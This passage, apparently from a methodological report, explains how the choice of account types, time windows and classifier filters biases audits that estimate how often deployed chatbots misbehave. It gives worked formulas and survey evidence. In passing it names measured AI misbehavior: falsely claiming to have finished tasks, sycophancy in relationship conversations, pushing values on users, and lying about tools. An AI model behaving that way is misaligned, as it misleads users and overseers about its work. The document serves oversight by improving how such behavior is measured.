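|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would always agree | 10% | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Never touch the setting | 70% | 30 | No | Yes |
| Would always refuse | 20% | 60 | No | No |

The true rate is 35 per 100,000. An audit would report 20 under the opt-in rule and about 29 under the opt-out rule. Switching from opt-in to opt-out would raise the reported rate by 44 percent with no change in the model or its users. An auditor who compares results from before and after such a switch should check the default as well as the model version.

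Retention periods can also leave users out of the logs. According to King and colleagues, Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training, and for five years otherwise. An auditor looking back six months would find few conversations from users who had opted out.

### The coverage bias formula

The earlier formula for selection error gives the size of the coverage bias. W is now the share of the target population that the frame leaves out, and p_in and p_out are the rates among covered and uncovered conversations:

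coverage bias = p_in − true rate = W × (p_in − p_out)

In a hypothetical case, the logs cover 70 percent of conversations. The model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 covered conversations and 80 of every 100,000 others, so the true rate is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38 per 100,000. The audit reports 20, a bias of 0.3 × (20 − 80) = −18 per 100,000. It understates the true rate by almost half, even if its sample of covered conversations is random and every label is right.

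If several groups are missing, each adds to the bias its share of all conversations times the difference between the covered rate and its own rate. Suppose the covered conversations have a rate of 20, and the uncovered 30 percent consists of API traffic (20 percent of all conversations, with a rate of 10) and temporary chats (10 percent, with a rate of 80). The API traffic adds 0.2 × (20 − 10) = +2 to the bias, and the temporary chats add 0.1 × (20 − 80) = −6. The total bias is −4, so the true rate is 24. Because errors from different groups can partly cancel, adding one missing group to the frame doesn't always improve the estimate. If the auditor gained access to only the API traffic, the reported rate would fall to about 17.8, further from the true rate.

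W must also use the same unit as the target. If business customers hold 5 percent of a company's accounts but send 40 percent of its messages, W is 40 percent for a rate per message.

### How consumer traffic differs from the rest

An auditor can often learn W from a company's traffic counts. The difference between p_in and p_out is harder to find, because the uncovered conversations are the ones that nobody has graded. The Economic Index gives some indirect evidence, since it covers both consumers and API customers. Appel and colleagues found these differences in the week of November 13 to 20, 2025:

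| | Claude.ai (Free, Pro, Max) | API |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 46% | 74% |
| User hands over the task with little back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |
| Teaching and coursework tasks | 16% | 4% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Task succeeded, in Claude's judgment | 67% | 49% |

The gap in success rates comes partly from the unit of analysis. A consumer whose request fails can explain it again, and the whole conversation may then count as a success, whereas API data records the failed attempt separately. Appel and colleagues suggest that the chance to clarify and correct may explain some of the difference.

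These figures make it likely that rates of misbehavior differ between the API and Claude.ai, though they don't measure those rates. Huang and colleagues found that Claude strongly resisted users far more often in creative writing than in software development. API traffic contains more coding and less creative work, so strong resistance is probably rarer there than on Claude.ai. Behaviors that arise mainly when nobody is checking each step, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, could be more common in API traffic.

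The mix of tasks also changes over time. In Anthropic's March 2026 report, *Learning curves*, the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18 percent on Claude.ai since August 2025 and risen by 14 percent in the API. As coding's share of chat conversations falls, an audit of consumer conversations would tend to find a higher rate of resistance even if Claude treated each kind of request as it did before.

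### Why free users can't stand in for paying users

An auditor with only free conversations can't assume that paying users have similar experiences. People choose their own tier (self-selection), and those who pay are likely to have different tasks and to use the model more. The paid product also differs, and may include a stronger model, higher usage limits and extra features. A free user may hit a limit before a conversation is long enough for some problems to appear.

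A gap between free and paid conversations therefore mixes the effects of the users with those of the product. Paid Claude.ai accounts can use every class of Claude model, and Anthropic found in March 2026 that paid users chose Opus, the most capable class, for 55 percent of computing and mathematical tasks but 45 percent of educational ones. Even within the paid tier, then, comparing Opus with the other models partly means comparing coding with tutoring.

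Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report tried more carefully to separate these influences, comparing two products instead of two tiers. Claude rated from 1 to 5 how much freedom users gave it to make decisions, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat products. About a third of the gap came from a different mix of outputs, and about two thirds from users delegating more for the same kind of output. For blog posts, the median chat conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

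Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. Opus handled 54 percent of Claude Code sessions and 10 percent of chat conversations, which might have explained the gap, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations with Sonnet, a less expensive class of model.

That comparison leaves out differences between the people who use each product. Someone who likes to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason, and would perhaps delegate more in a chat window too. A survey in the same report suggests such sorting. Among about 9,700 respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage, the share of sessions that took place in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, after adjusting for occupation. Only 12 percent of the respondents were women, so the estimate rests on a fairly small group.

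Statistical controls can rule out some explanations for a difference between users without showing which of the remaining ones are right. In the March data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The advantage shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and was about 4 points with further controls for model, country and type of use. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better with experience. People who got poor results may also have stopped using it, which would leave their conversations out of the later logs.

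To estimate a rate across all tiers, an auditor needs conversations from each tier but doesn't need to know why the tiers differ. Predicting what would happen if free users received the paid product also requires separating the effect of the users from the effect of the product. The most convincing way to do this would be an experiment in which the company upgrades a random group of free users and compares them with the free users it didn't upgrade.

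### Why a larger sample doesn't help

A larger sample from the same frame leaves coverage bias unchanged. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expressed the same problem in a form that allows a direct comparison with random sampling. For any set of n records from a population of N, whether random or not,

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f = n/N is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the behavior across the population. For a behavior that either occurs or doesn't, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the rate at which it occurs. The term ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between being in the data and showing the behavior.

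The formula's derivation uses two values for each conversation. R is 1 if the conversation is in the data and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 if not.

1. The rate in the data is the population average of R × Y divided by f.
2. Subtracting the true rate, which is the average of Y, leaves the covariance of R and Y divided by f.
3. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, here ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ.
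4. Dividing by f gives the formula.

Because this is only algebra, it holds for every dataset, provided that the labels are correct.

In a hypothetical example, a company asks users to donate conversations and receives 700,000 of the 70 million in the target population. The behavior occurs in half of all conversations, and the correlation between donating and the behavior is 0.005. The donated fraction, f, is 0.01, so the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95 percent margin for 700,000 conversations is 0.12 points, so the true rate lies far outside the reported interval.

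The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would be about as accurate. For a large population it is approximately

effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

In the example, this is 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025), or about 404. The 700,000 donated conversations are about as informative as 404 drawn at random.

For a given correlation, the effective sample size in this formula depends only on the share of the population in the data. If the company's traffic grew to 700 million conversations and users donated 7 million, with the same correlation, the effective sample size would still be 404. The reported margin would shrink to about 0.04 points, but the error would still be 2.5 points.

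In a large survey of the 2016 American election, Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 between having an answer in the data and voting for Donald Trump, which means that Trump voters were slightly less likely than others to be in the data. Even a correlation this small would make answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, roughly 2.3 million people, only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

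For rare behaviors, even smaller correlations matter. If a behavior occurs in 38 of every 100,000 conversations and the data hold 1 percent of traffic, Meng's limits imply that the correlation cannot fall below about −0.002, the value at which the data contain no cases. A correlation of +0.005 would raise the reported rate from 38 to about 135 per 100,000.

An auditor can't calculate ρ from the data alone, because every conversation in the data has R = 1. The auditor also needs the true rate from an outside source, such as an election result.

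The identity also needs care when an audit samples at random. Huang and colleagues drew their 700,000 conversations at random from one week of Free and Pro traffic, whereas the conversations in the example were donated. For a claim about that week and those plans, random sampling adds only ordinary sampling error, and the figure of 404 does not apply. An auditor making a claim about all of Claude's traffic should apply the identity to the gap between the frame (that week's Free and Pro conversations) and the target (all traffic). R is then 1 for every conversation in the frame, sampled or not, and f is the share of the target that the frame covers.

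The identity gives the same answer as the coverage bias formula when f equals 1 − W. In the earlier example, with rates of 20 and 80 per 100,000 and 30 percent of conversations uncovered, ρ is about −0.014. Most researchers would dismiss a correlation that small as trivial, even though the rates in covered and uncovered conversations differ by a factor of four.

### Evidence from vaccine surveys

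The COVID-19 vaccination campaign gave researchers a rare chance to test large surveys against official counts. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three online surveys of American adults with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC):

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
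|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4.2 points |

The 95 percent intervals from the smallest survey contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The intervals from the Facebook survey were too narrow to see on a chart and centered on the wrong value. Bradley and colleagues calculated that its effective sample size for estimating the national rate in April 2021 was less than 10.

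The Facebook survey resembles a log audit because it missed many people. Its designers invited a random sample of active Facebook users only, and many of them didn't answer. People without a four-year college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. The Census Bureau adjusted its own survey for education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May, so those traits explain only part of the error. Axios–Ipsos put more effort into coverage by recruiting its panel by mail from a list of postal addresses and giving tablets and internet access to people who had none.

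The pattern appeared again in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) reported that the international version of the Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 responses and an average error of 37 percent, while a survey with a median of 2,700 responses had an average error of 14 percent. But designed surveys can also be inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 estimates of vaccination in Germany with a benchmark and found that 29 differed significantly from it, mostly because they were too high.

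Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), the Facebook survey's designers, objected to the criticism in an early version of the American study in *Big data, big problems*. They accepted that their survey overestimated vaccination, but they had built it to detect changes and compare places, which a biased survey can do if its bias stays roughly constant. They found that ranking the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did would have required a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021 and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. They also noted that Meng's identity does not account for measurement error. If some respondents misreport their vaccination, the calculated correlation combines the effects of their errors with those of selection.

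Both sides have a point, partly because they were judging the survey for different purposes. Its ranking of states did improve, and Bradley and colleagues also report that it agreed much better with the CDC's ranking in May than in March. But the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it overstated how fast vaccination was rising.

An audit of consumer conversations may correctly rank topics by how often the model misbehaves in them, even if its overall rate is wrong for the company's full traffic, as long as including the missing users would not change the order. Estimating a trend is riskier, because the gap in misbehavior rates between covered and uncovered conversations must stay the same while users move between products and companies change their privacy defaults.

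## Sampling from a short time window

A sample's dates limit its frame just as account types do. Huang and colleagues drew their main sample from a single week in February 2025, and they list the "short timeframe" among the study's limitations. The short timeframe doesn't weaken a claim about that week, but readers tend to take a published rate as a description of how a model generally behaves, and the sample covers only one week of that behavior.

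### Why more conversations from the same week don't help much

Suppose an auditor wants a model's average rate over a year and picks a week at random. The result can miss the yearly average because that week was unusual, or because the sampled conversations were unusual for the week. If the auditor picks m weeks at random and grades n conversations from each, the variance of the estimate is approximately

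variance = B² / m + p(1 − p) / (m × n)

where p is the yearly rate and B is the standard deviation of the true weekly rates around it. The usual margin of error includes only the second term. Grading more conversations from the same week shrinks that term and leaves B² untouched.

In this invented example, the yearly rate is 3 percent and B is 0.4 percentage points:

| Sample | Usual 95 percent margin | Margin including variation between weeks |
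|---|---|---|
| One week, 3,000 conversations | ±0.61 points | ±0.99 points |
| One week, 300,000 conversations | ±0.06 points | ±0.79 points |
| Twelve weeks, 25,000 conversations each | ±0.06 points | ±0.23 points |

Grading 300,000 conversations from one week instead of 3,000 reduces the real margin of error by only a fifth. Spreading those 300,000 conversations over twelve weeks reduces it by about 70 percent.

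Huang and colleagues' data contain a small real example of variation between weeks. Their filter rated 44.0 percent of the main sample subjective, but 42.8 percent of a second representative sample, from February 27 to March 6. With samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.14 points, about a ninth of the actual gap. A 1.2-point difference wouldn't matter for most purposes, but these two windows were only two days apart.

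### What makes one week differ from another

Holidays and news mostly affect how often a behavior appears in traffic by changing the share of conversations in each context, while new models and instructions mostly change how the model behaves within each context.

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report found that personal use made up about 35 percent of chat conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent on weekends. A sample of exactly seven days includes weekdays and weekends in their usual proportion. The dates February 18 to 25 include two Tuesdays if both end dates count, which is a minor imbalance, but a three-day sample could greatly over- or underrepresent personal use.

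School calendars affect usage for whole weeks at a time. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of Claude.ai conversations, and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent. Anthropic compared countries and found that coursework fell by 12 percentage points where most students were on break and by 5 points where school was in session. School breaks therefore explain only part of the decline.

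Particular dates can also matter. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, 2026, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on April 16. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied about 144,000 conversations a day with Microsoft's Copilot from January 7 to September 25, 2025. Conversations about relationships spiked on Valentine's Day, and some school-related topics declined over the summer. The study ranks topics instead of giving their shares, so the size of the Valentine's Day spike is unknown. A spike like this could still affect an audit of sycophancy, because Claude was far more sycophantic in relationship conversations than in most others.

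The people using a product change too. Programming was much more common on Copilot in January than in September. Costa-Gomes and colleagues think existing users probably broadened their habits while less technical people joined. An advertising campaign can bring in new users within days. Anthropic's sample covered February 5 to 12, 2026, when its Super Bowl advertisements attracted many first-time users.

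Claude Opus 4.6 also came out that week. A release can almost overnight change which model an audit measures. Huang and colleagues' main sample contained no conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they collected 700,000 of them from the window that began two days later.

A company can also change how a model behaves without releasing a new one, by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. New features can change behavior too. A chatbot that gains access to users' email, for example, can make mistakes with email that were impossible the week before. Williams and colleagues also include privacy updates, since these can change which conversations are available for study.

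Several of these changes often happen together. Appel and colleagues reported that use of Claude.ai shifted during eight months in which the models improved, the product gained features and the consumer base broadened. An auditor who sees a rate change over such a period can't tell from the dates alone which of these caused it.

### How much misbehavior rates vary

Most of this evidence concerns what people ask, but Williams and colleagues studied misbehavior directly, using weekly rates from ChatGPT. For each category, such as harassment or lying about tools, they compared how much the rate varied from week to week while the same model was in use with how much it differed between one model and its successor. They measured both as ratios, so a rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000 replies is a factor of two. They excluded weeks with less than half the median sample size. They also excluded GPT-5.4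 because its data covered too little of its time in use.

In the median category, the rate varied more within a model's deployment than between adjacent deployments, so the choice of week could affect a typical behavior's measured rate more than the choice of model. Above the 75th percentile, the pattern reversed, and the largest changes came with new models. Both results appeared between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, as unsafe replies about self-harm stayed at about 5.5 per 100,000 while extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0.

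According to the paper, OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in use. Some of the variation within deployments may therefore come from deliberate changes to the model's behavior. Chance probably contributes too. The paper lists about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations over roughly 14 weeks. If the weekly rates came from that sample, an average week had about 14,000 conversations, and a behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 would appear only once or twice. The weekly rate could then double or halve by chance.

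In another of the paper's comparisons, the researchers kept the model and its settings fixed. They had GPT-5.4 write new replies to users' messages from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own. The largest difference in any category's misbehavior rate between the two sets was about 2.5-fold. System prompt updates can't explain this difference, because both sets of replies came from the same setup. But it may partly come from the earlier replies in each conversation, which GPT-5.2 had written in one set and GPT-5.4 in the other.

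### How prompts change over months

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured how much users' requests change over a longer period. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. They took the first message of each English conversation from April 2023 to May 2024 and divided these messages by date into 12 periods, which they call months.

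Each of the study's 192 settings pairs one set of prompts for training a model with another for testing it. In 64 of them, the test prompts come from a later month than the training prompts. The others compare groups of users (56) or places (72).

Seegmiller and Preum measured similarity with MAUVE, a score based on embeddings that is near 1 when two collections of text are alike and near 0 when they are very different. Randomly chosen sets of prompts averaged 0.96. Sets from different times averaged 0.54, and the score fell as the time between them grew. When the researchers read 30 pairs of earlier and later prompts, the later ones tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions.

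They then tested whether the shift affects performance by training two versions of three small open models, one on prompts and replies up to a certain month and the other on data that ran through the test month. GPT-4o compared the two versions' replies to 100 test prompts in each setting. The models with older data lost 44 percent of the comparisons, won 37 percent and tied the rest.

That is a modest disadvantage. The paper's abstract gives a much higher average loss rate of 73 percent, but this figure combines all three kinds of settings. The models lost about 87 percent of comparisons when the test prompts came from a different group of users and 88 percent when they came from a different place.

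The MAUVE scores are more relevant to a log audit than the loss rates, which concern the value of fresh training data rather than how one finished model behaves in different weeks. The scores show that prompts from one part of a year can poorly represent prompts from another, at least on a free website in 2023 and 2024. They don't show how much a deployed model's misbehavior would change as a result.

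### Why a short window favors frequent users

The length of a window also affects which users appear in it. Suppose that someone uses a chatbot on any given day with probability p, independently of other days. The chance of no activity on one day is 1 − p, and the chance of no activity for k days in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance that the person appears at least once is therefore

chance of appearing = 1 − (1 − p)^k

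| Typical use | One day | Seven days | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Once a week | 14% | 66% | 99% |
| Once a month | 3% | 21% | 61% |
| Once every 90 days | 1% | 8% | 27% |

These figures assume that the auditor has every conversation from the window. If the auditor has only a sample of them, light users are even less likely to appear.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) derived this formula in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* for experiments in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. In their example, a website has 100 users who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day experiment would include about 150 people, and two thirds of them would be daily users, although daily users are half of all users.

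The effect on an audit depends on whether the rate counts users or conversations. In an invented population, 200 people use the model daily and 800 use it monthly, with one conversation on each active day. The model misbehaves in 1 percent of the daily users' conversations and 5 percent of the monthly users'.

| Window | Daily users included | Monthly users included | Average over users | Rate per conversation |
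|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 200 | 169 | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Four weeks | 200 | 490 | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Whole population | 200 | 800 | 4.2% | 1.5% |

The one-week audit understates the average over users by a third, because most monthly users don't appear in it. The rate per conversation is correct for any of the windows, because monthly users supply about 12 percent of conversations both in a typical week and over the year.

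Lengthening the window reduces the bias slowly. Under the assumptions in Wang and colleagues' paper, doubling the length of an experiment only halves the bias. They propose a correction called the jackknife. The analyst calculates the result for all k days, recalculates it with each day left out in turn, and combines the results:

corrected result = k × (result for all days) − (k − 1) × (average result with one day left out)

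The correction leaves out a day to measure how the result changes in a shorter window, then uses that change to extrapolate to a longer one. In a simulated 14-day experiment with a true effect of 0.333, it reduced the average bias from 0.022 to about −0.002. It worked less well when users also reacted to the novelty of the change, reducing the bias from 0.037 to 0.013.

Both the formula and the correction assume steady habits, but people may use a chatbot heavily for one project and then stop. Someone with 12 active days a year, all within the same two weeks, would appear in about 5 percent of possible one-week windows, whereas the formula gives about 21 percent. The number of such people can't be calculated from a single week of data.

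### An interval that treats weeks as clusters

An auditor with conversations from several weeks can measure the variation between them and include it in the margin of error. The simplest method treats each week as a single observation. In this invented example, the auditor grades 10,000 conversations from each of six weeks, picked at random from a year with steady traffic:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
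|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the behavior | 250 | 310 | 280 | 400 | 330 | 290 |
| Rate | 2.5% | 3.1% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

1. Average the weekly rates, which gives 3.1 percent.
2. Subtract the average from each rate, square the differences and add them up. The total is 1.34.
3. Divide by the number of weeks minus one and take the square root. The standard deviation is √(1.34 / 5), or about 0.52 points.
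4. Divide by the square root of the number of weeks. The standard error is 0.52 / √6, or about 0.21 points.
5. Multiply by 2.57, the value from Student's t distribution for six observations. It replaces the usual 1.96 because six weeks give only a rough idea of how much weeks vary.

The margin is ±0.54 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 2.6 to 3.6 percent. The usual formula for 60,000 independent conversations gives a margin about a quarter as wide, ±0.14 points. The effective sample size is about 6,700.

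Grading ten times as many conversations from the same six weeks would reduce the margin only from about 0.54 to 0.52 points. Grading 10,000 conversations from each of twelve weeks would reduce the margin to about 0.33 points, if the weekly rates varied as much as they did over the six weeks.

The calculation requires weeks that represent the whole period the claim covers. Six weeks in a row tend to resemble one another, so an interval calculated from them will usually be too narrow for a claim about the year. If traffic varies a lot from week to week, the auditor should give busier weeks more weight when estimating a rate per conversation. An auditor who samples every week of the year needs to allow for variation between weeks only when making claims about other years.

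With two weeks, the method works but gives very little information. The shares of subjective conversations in Huang and colleagues' two representative samples, 44.0 and 42.8 percent, give an average of 43.4 percent with a margin of roughly ±8 points. The multiplier for two observations is 12.7, because a single difference is a very unreliable estimate of how much weeks usually vary. With one week, there is no difference to measure, so the method can't produce an interval. The auditor then has to limit the claim to that week or use an estimate of the variation from another study.

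### Choosing a window

Several short windows spread over months are the best choice for a claim about a year. They cover different seasons and let the auditor calculate an interval like the one above. They need not add grading work, since 700,000 conversations spread over a year come to about 1,900 a day. But the audit takes a year to complete, and the company may replace the model during that time, so the result can describe a mixture of models. The auditor also has to collect conversations as they occur, because a company may delete some of them after 30 days. Anthropic's June 2026 report sampled continuously, taking some conversations from every day, whereas its earlier Economic Index reports each used seven-day samples.

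A window around a release suits an audit of a new model. Williams and colleagues decided in advance to measure GPT-5.4 from 7 to 21 days after its release. Skipping the first week probably excludes some people who are only trying the model. Comparing the result with the previous model's is difficult, since other things may have changed at the same time. In February 2026, an auditor comparing Opus 4.6 with its predecessor would have had to separate the effect of the model from the effects of school breaks and the Super Bowl advertisements.

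Using only the latest data makes sense for predicting the next few weeks. Williams and colleagues took conversations from long periods, which offer broader coverage and more protection against seasonal changes. After seeing how much rates varied within deployments, they suggested that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. But a recent window is a weaker basis for claims about the rest of the year. Conversations from late December, for example, would include little coursework and could be very misleading about how the model treats students in October.

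## Keeping only the conversations a classifier selects

Account types and dates determine which conversations an auditor can sample. An inclusion filter then removes some of the sampled conversations. Auditors have good reasons to filter. In a study of medical advice, for example, coding sessions are irrelevant, and grading them would cost money and add false alarms. But a filter can also select conversations by the behavior the audit is meant to measure.

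A classifier that reads only the user's request makes the same decision whatever the model replied, but one that also reads the reply may keep or drop the same request depending on how the model handled it.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model lectures people who ask about alcohol. A filter that reads only the user's request keeps all of these conversations. A filter that reads the whole conversation and keeps those "about health choices" might drop the question "How much alcohol is in a bottle of wine?" when the model gives only a number, but keep it when the model adds advice about drinking less. The measured rate of lecturing would then be too high, because the filter removes many of the plain answers but keeps the lectures.

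### Reading only the user's side

Labeling by request is practical on a large scale. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared a year of ChatGPT conversations, and a language model classified 3.4 million conversations using only the person's side of each. The project found that health was the largest of 28 subjects, at about one conversation in ten.

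Even the user's messages aren't fully independent of the model, because later ones respond to its earlier replies. If the model answers the wine question with advice about drinking, the user may write back about their health, and a filter that reads all the user's messages would then keep the conversation. A filter that reads only the first message avoids this problem, because the user writes that message before the model does anything, but it misses conversations that reach the topic later.

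An auditor can avoid this by selecting turns instead of conversations. The filter reads the conversation up to a particular user message, and the grader labels only the reply that follows. The earlier replies can still differ between the models being compared. One advantage of the method Williams and colleagues used is that it removes this difference, because a new model continues a fixed conversation.

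*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, similarly separates its labeling. A language model labels the user's turns and the chatbot's turns in two independent passes, to keep the labels for one side from influencing those for the other. The separation is partial because each pass includes up to four earlier turns as context.

### What the subjectivity filter asked

The filter in *Values in the Wild* was applied to whole transcripts, and its prompt includes criteria about both the request and the reply. The opening question is whether the assistant has to make subjective judgments to complete the task, which mainly concerns the request. The examples for each level are also requests, such as "Debug this function" for mostly objective and "Plan a 2-week Italy itinerary" for mostly subjective. But the first step of the decision is "Can the response be verified against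 definitive standards?", and Huang and colleagues describe the filter as assessing whether the AI's responses rely on facts or require interpretation.

A filter meant to keep subjective conversations might drop those in which a model answers a value question with only facts. If a user asks "Should I become a vegetarian?" and the model replies with just figures on protein and carbon emissions, every statement can be checked, so the filter might rate the conversation objective and drop it. If a model often answers this way, the audit would miss many of its most neutral replies and make it appear more opinionated than it is.

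The study doesn't show how often this happened. Because the prompt's examples are all requests, the filter may have relied mostly on what users asked. One of the paper's sample outputs supports this. A user asked for proof that currency trading violates Islamic law, the model declined to take a side and summarized scholars' views, and the filter still kept the conversation. But this is one case, and it comes from the public WildChat collection rather than Claude's traffic.

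In another sample output, the filter kept a conversation in which a user wanted shorter product titles for an online shop. The decision step classifies this task as subjective because no title is provably correct, although the task has little to do with anyone's personal values. Routine writing tasks like this may help explain why "helpfulness" and "professionalism" top the published list.

The filter could also have changed the 3.0 percent rate of strong resistance, because that label includes any conversation in which Claude refused a request. A request for instructions to make an illegal drug has a factual answer, so the filter might rate the conversation objective and remove it. It might also treat the refusal as a subjective judgment and keep the conversation. Without labels for the removed conversations, it isn't clear whether the filter raised or lowered the rate.

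### The causal diagram

A causal diagram uses arrows to show what affects what. For a filter that reads the whole conversation, it has four arrows:

- **Request → reply:** what the user asks affects what the model writes.
- **Model → reply:** different models answer the same request differently.
- **Request → kept:** the filter keeps some kinds of request more often than others.
- **Reply → kept:** the filter's decision also depends on the model's answer.

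The behavior under study is a feature of the reply, so the last arrow makes inclusion depend on that behavior. A filter that reads only the request has no such arrow, so if two models receive the same mix of requests, their filtered logs also have the same mix and the auditor can compare them directly.

When the last arrow is present, "kept" is a collider, a variable that two or more others affect. Looking only at cases with one value of a collider can create a relationship between its causes. Here, a borderline request stays in the data only if the model answered it in a certain way. Two models can therefore have different mixes of requests after filtering, even if an experimenter assigned users to them at random.

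The filter can rank two models in the wrong order, as in this invented example. Both models receive the same 1,000 value questions, and the auditor wants to know how often each one pushes a value on the user.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with bare facts | 400 | 100 |
| Answers with advice | 600 | 900 |
| Advice that pushes a value on the user | 72 | 90 |
| Rate after a request filter | 7.2% | 9.0% |
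| Rate after a filter that keeps only advice | 12.0% | 10.0% |

Model B is more likely than model A to push a value on users who ask a value question. The reply filter reverses this ranking because it removes 400 of model A's neutral answers and only 100 of model B's. The 12 and 10 percent rates correctly describe how each model behaves when it gives advice, but they don't measure how it treats people who ask value questions.

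The filter can also produce different measured rates for models that behave identically on the questions of interest. Suppose models A and B each receive 500 clear value questions and 500 borderline ones, and each resists the user in 20 of the clear ones and none of the borderline ones. The filter keeps all the clear questions, but it keeps only 100 of A's borderline questions and 400 of B's, because B's replies contain more interpretation. The measured rate is then 20 out of 600 (3.3 percent) for A and 20 out of 900 (2.2 percent) for B.

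Huang and colleagues compared models after filtering their conversations. The filter kept 62.1 percent of the Claude 3 Opus sample and 43.1 percent of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet sample. Much of this gap probably came from what users asked for, since Opus handled more academic and creative writing. Some of it could have come from Opus writing more interpretive replies, and the published counts can't separate the two.

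Still, the filter is unlikely to explain why Opus strongly resisted users more often overall. Opus did so in 9.5 percent of its subjective conversations, which made up 62.1 percent of its total, so it did so in at least 5.9 percent of all its conversations. The same calculation gives at least 0.9 percent for 3.7 Sonnet. To match even Opus's minimum, Sonnet would have had to strongly resist users in about 9 percent of the conversations that the filter removed, compared with 2.1 percent of those it kept. That is implausible because the removed conversations mostly concern facts.

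The comparison for software development is weaker. The prompt treats debugging as mostly objective and application design questions as mostly subjective. The rates of strong resistance in software tasks therefore describe design discussions better than they describe coding help in general. If the filter separates objective from subjective differently depending on which model replied, the models' rates may also cover different kinds of work.

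### How many conversations the filter misplaced

*Values in the Wild* says in its main text that reviewers found the filter 94 percent accurate in separating subjective from objective conversations. According to the appendix, the filter chose the exact level on the four-level scale in 94.4 percent of the 90 conversations that reviewers checked, and it correctly kept or dropped 97.8 percent of them. The main text therefore seems to report the accuracy of the exact level, but 97.8 percent is the relevant figure for the filter's decisions.

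Either figure gives a rough idea of how many conversations ended up on the wrong side. Let k be the share that the filter kept, and write se for its sensitivity to subjective conversations and sp for its specificity. The kept share consists of subjective conversations that the filter caught and objective ones that it let through by mistake. If s is the true share of subjective conversations, then

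k = se × s + (1 − sp) × (1 − s)

which gives

s = (k + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

With k at 44 percent and both error rates at 6 percent, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The true share of subjective conversations is (0.44 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.94 + 0.94 − 1), or 43.2 percent.
2. Objective conversations that the filter kept make up 0.06 × 56.8 = 3.4 percent of the sample. Dividing by 0.44 shows that they are about 7.7 percent of the kept conversations.
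3. Subjective conversations that it dropped make up 0.06 × 43.2 = 2.6 percent of the sample. Dividing by 0.56 shows that they are about 4.6 percent of the dropped conversations.

That would mean roughly 24,000 objective conversations in the analysis and 18,000 subjective ones missing from it. Those numbers change a great deal if the two error rates differ:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True subjective share | Objective among the kept | Subjective among the dropped |
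|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | 97.8% | 43.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 94% | 94% | 43.2% | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 98% | 47.7% | 2.4% | 8.5% |
| 98% | 90% | 38.6% | 13.9% | 1.4% |

The last three rows all have an overall accuracy of about 93 or 94 percent. The filter loses about 33,000 subjective conversations in the third row and about 5,000 in the fourth.

The reviewers' check can't show which row is closest to the truth. It found two errors in 90 conversations, and Huang and colleagues don't report whether the filter wrongly kept or wrongly dropped them. An exact 95 percent confidence interval for the overall error rate runs from about 0.3 to 7.8 percent. Conversations that users submit as feedback may also be easier or harder to classify than ordinary traffic. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test whether reviewers agreed with one another.

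These calculations assume that the reviewers' judgments are correct and that the filter's error rates are the same in every kind of conversation. If the filter misses subjective conversations more often when the model answers factually, its sensitivity differs between models. Including the missed conversations would hardly change the measured frequency of common values such as "helpfulness", but it could noticeably change that of a rare behavior if many of its cases were among them.

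### Filters for work and for prohibited content

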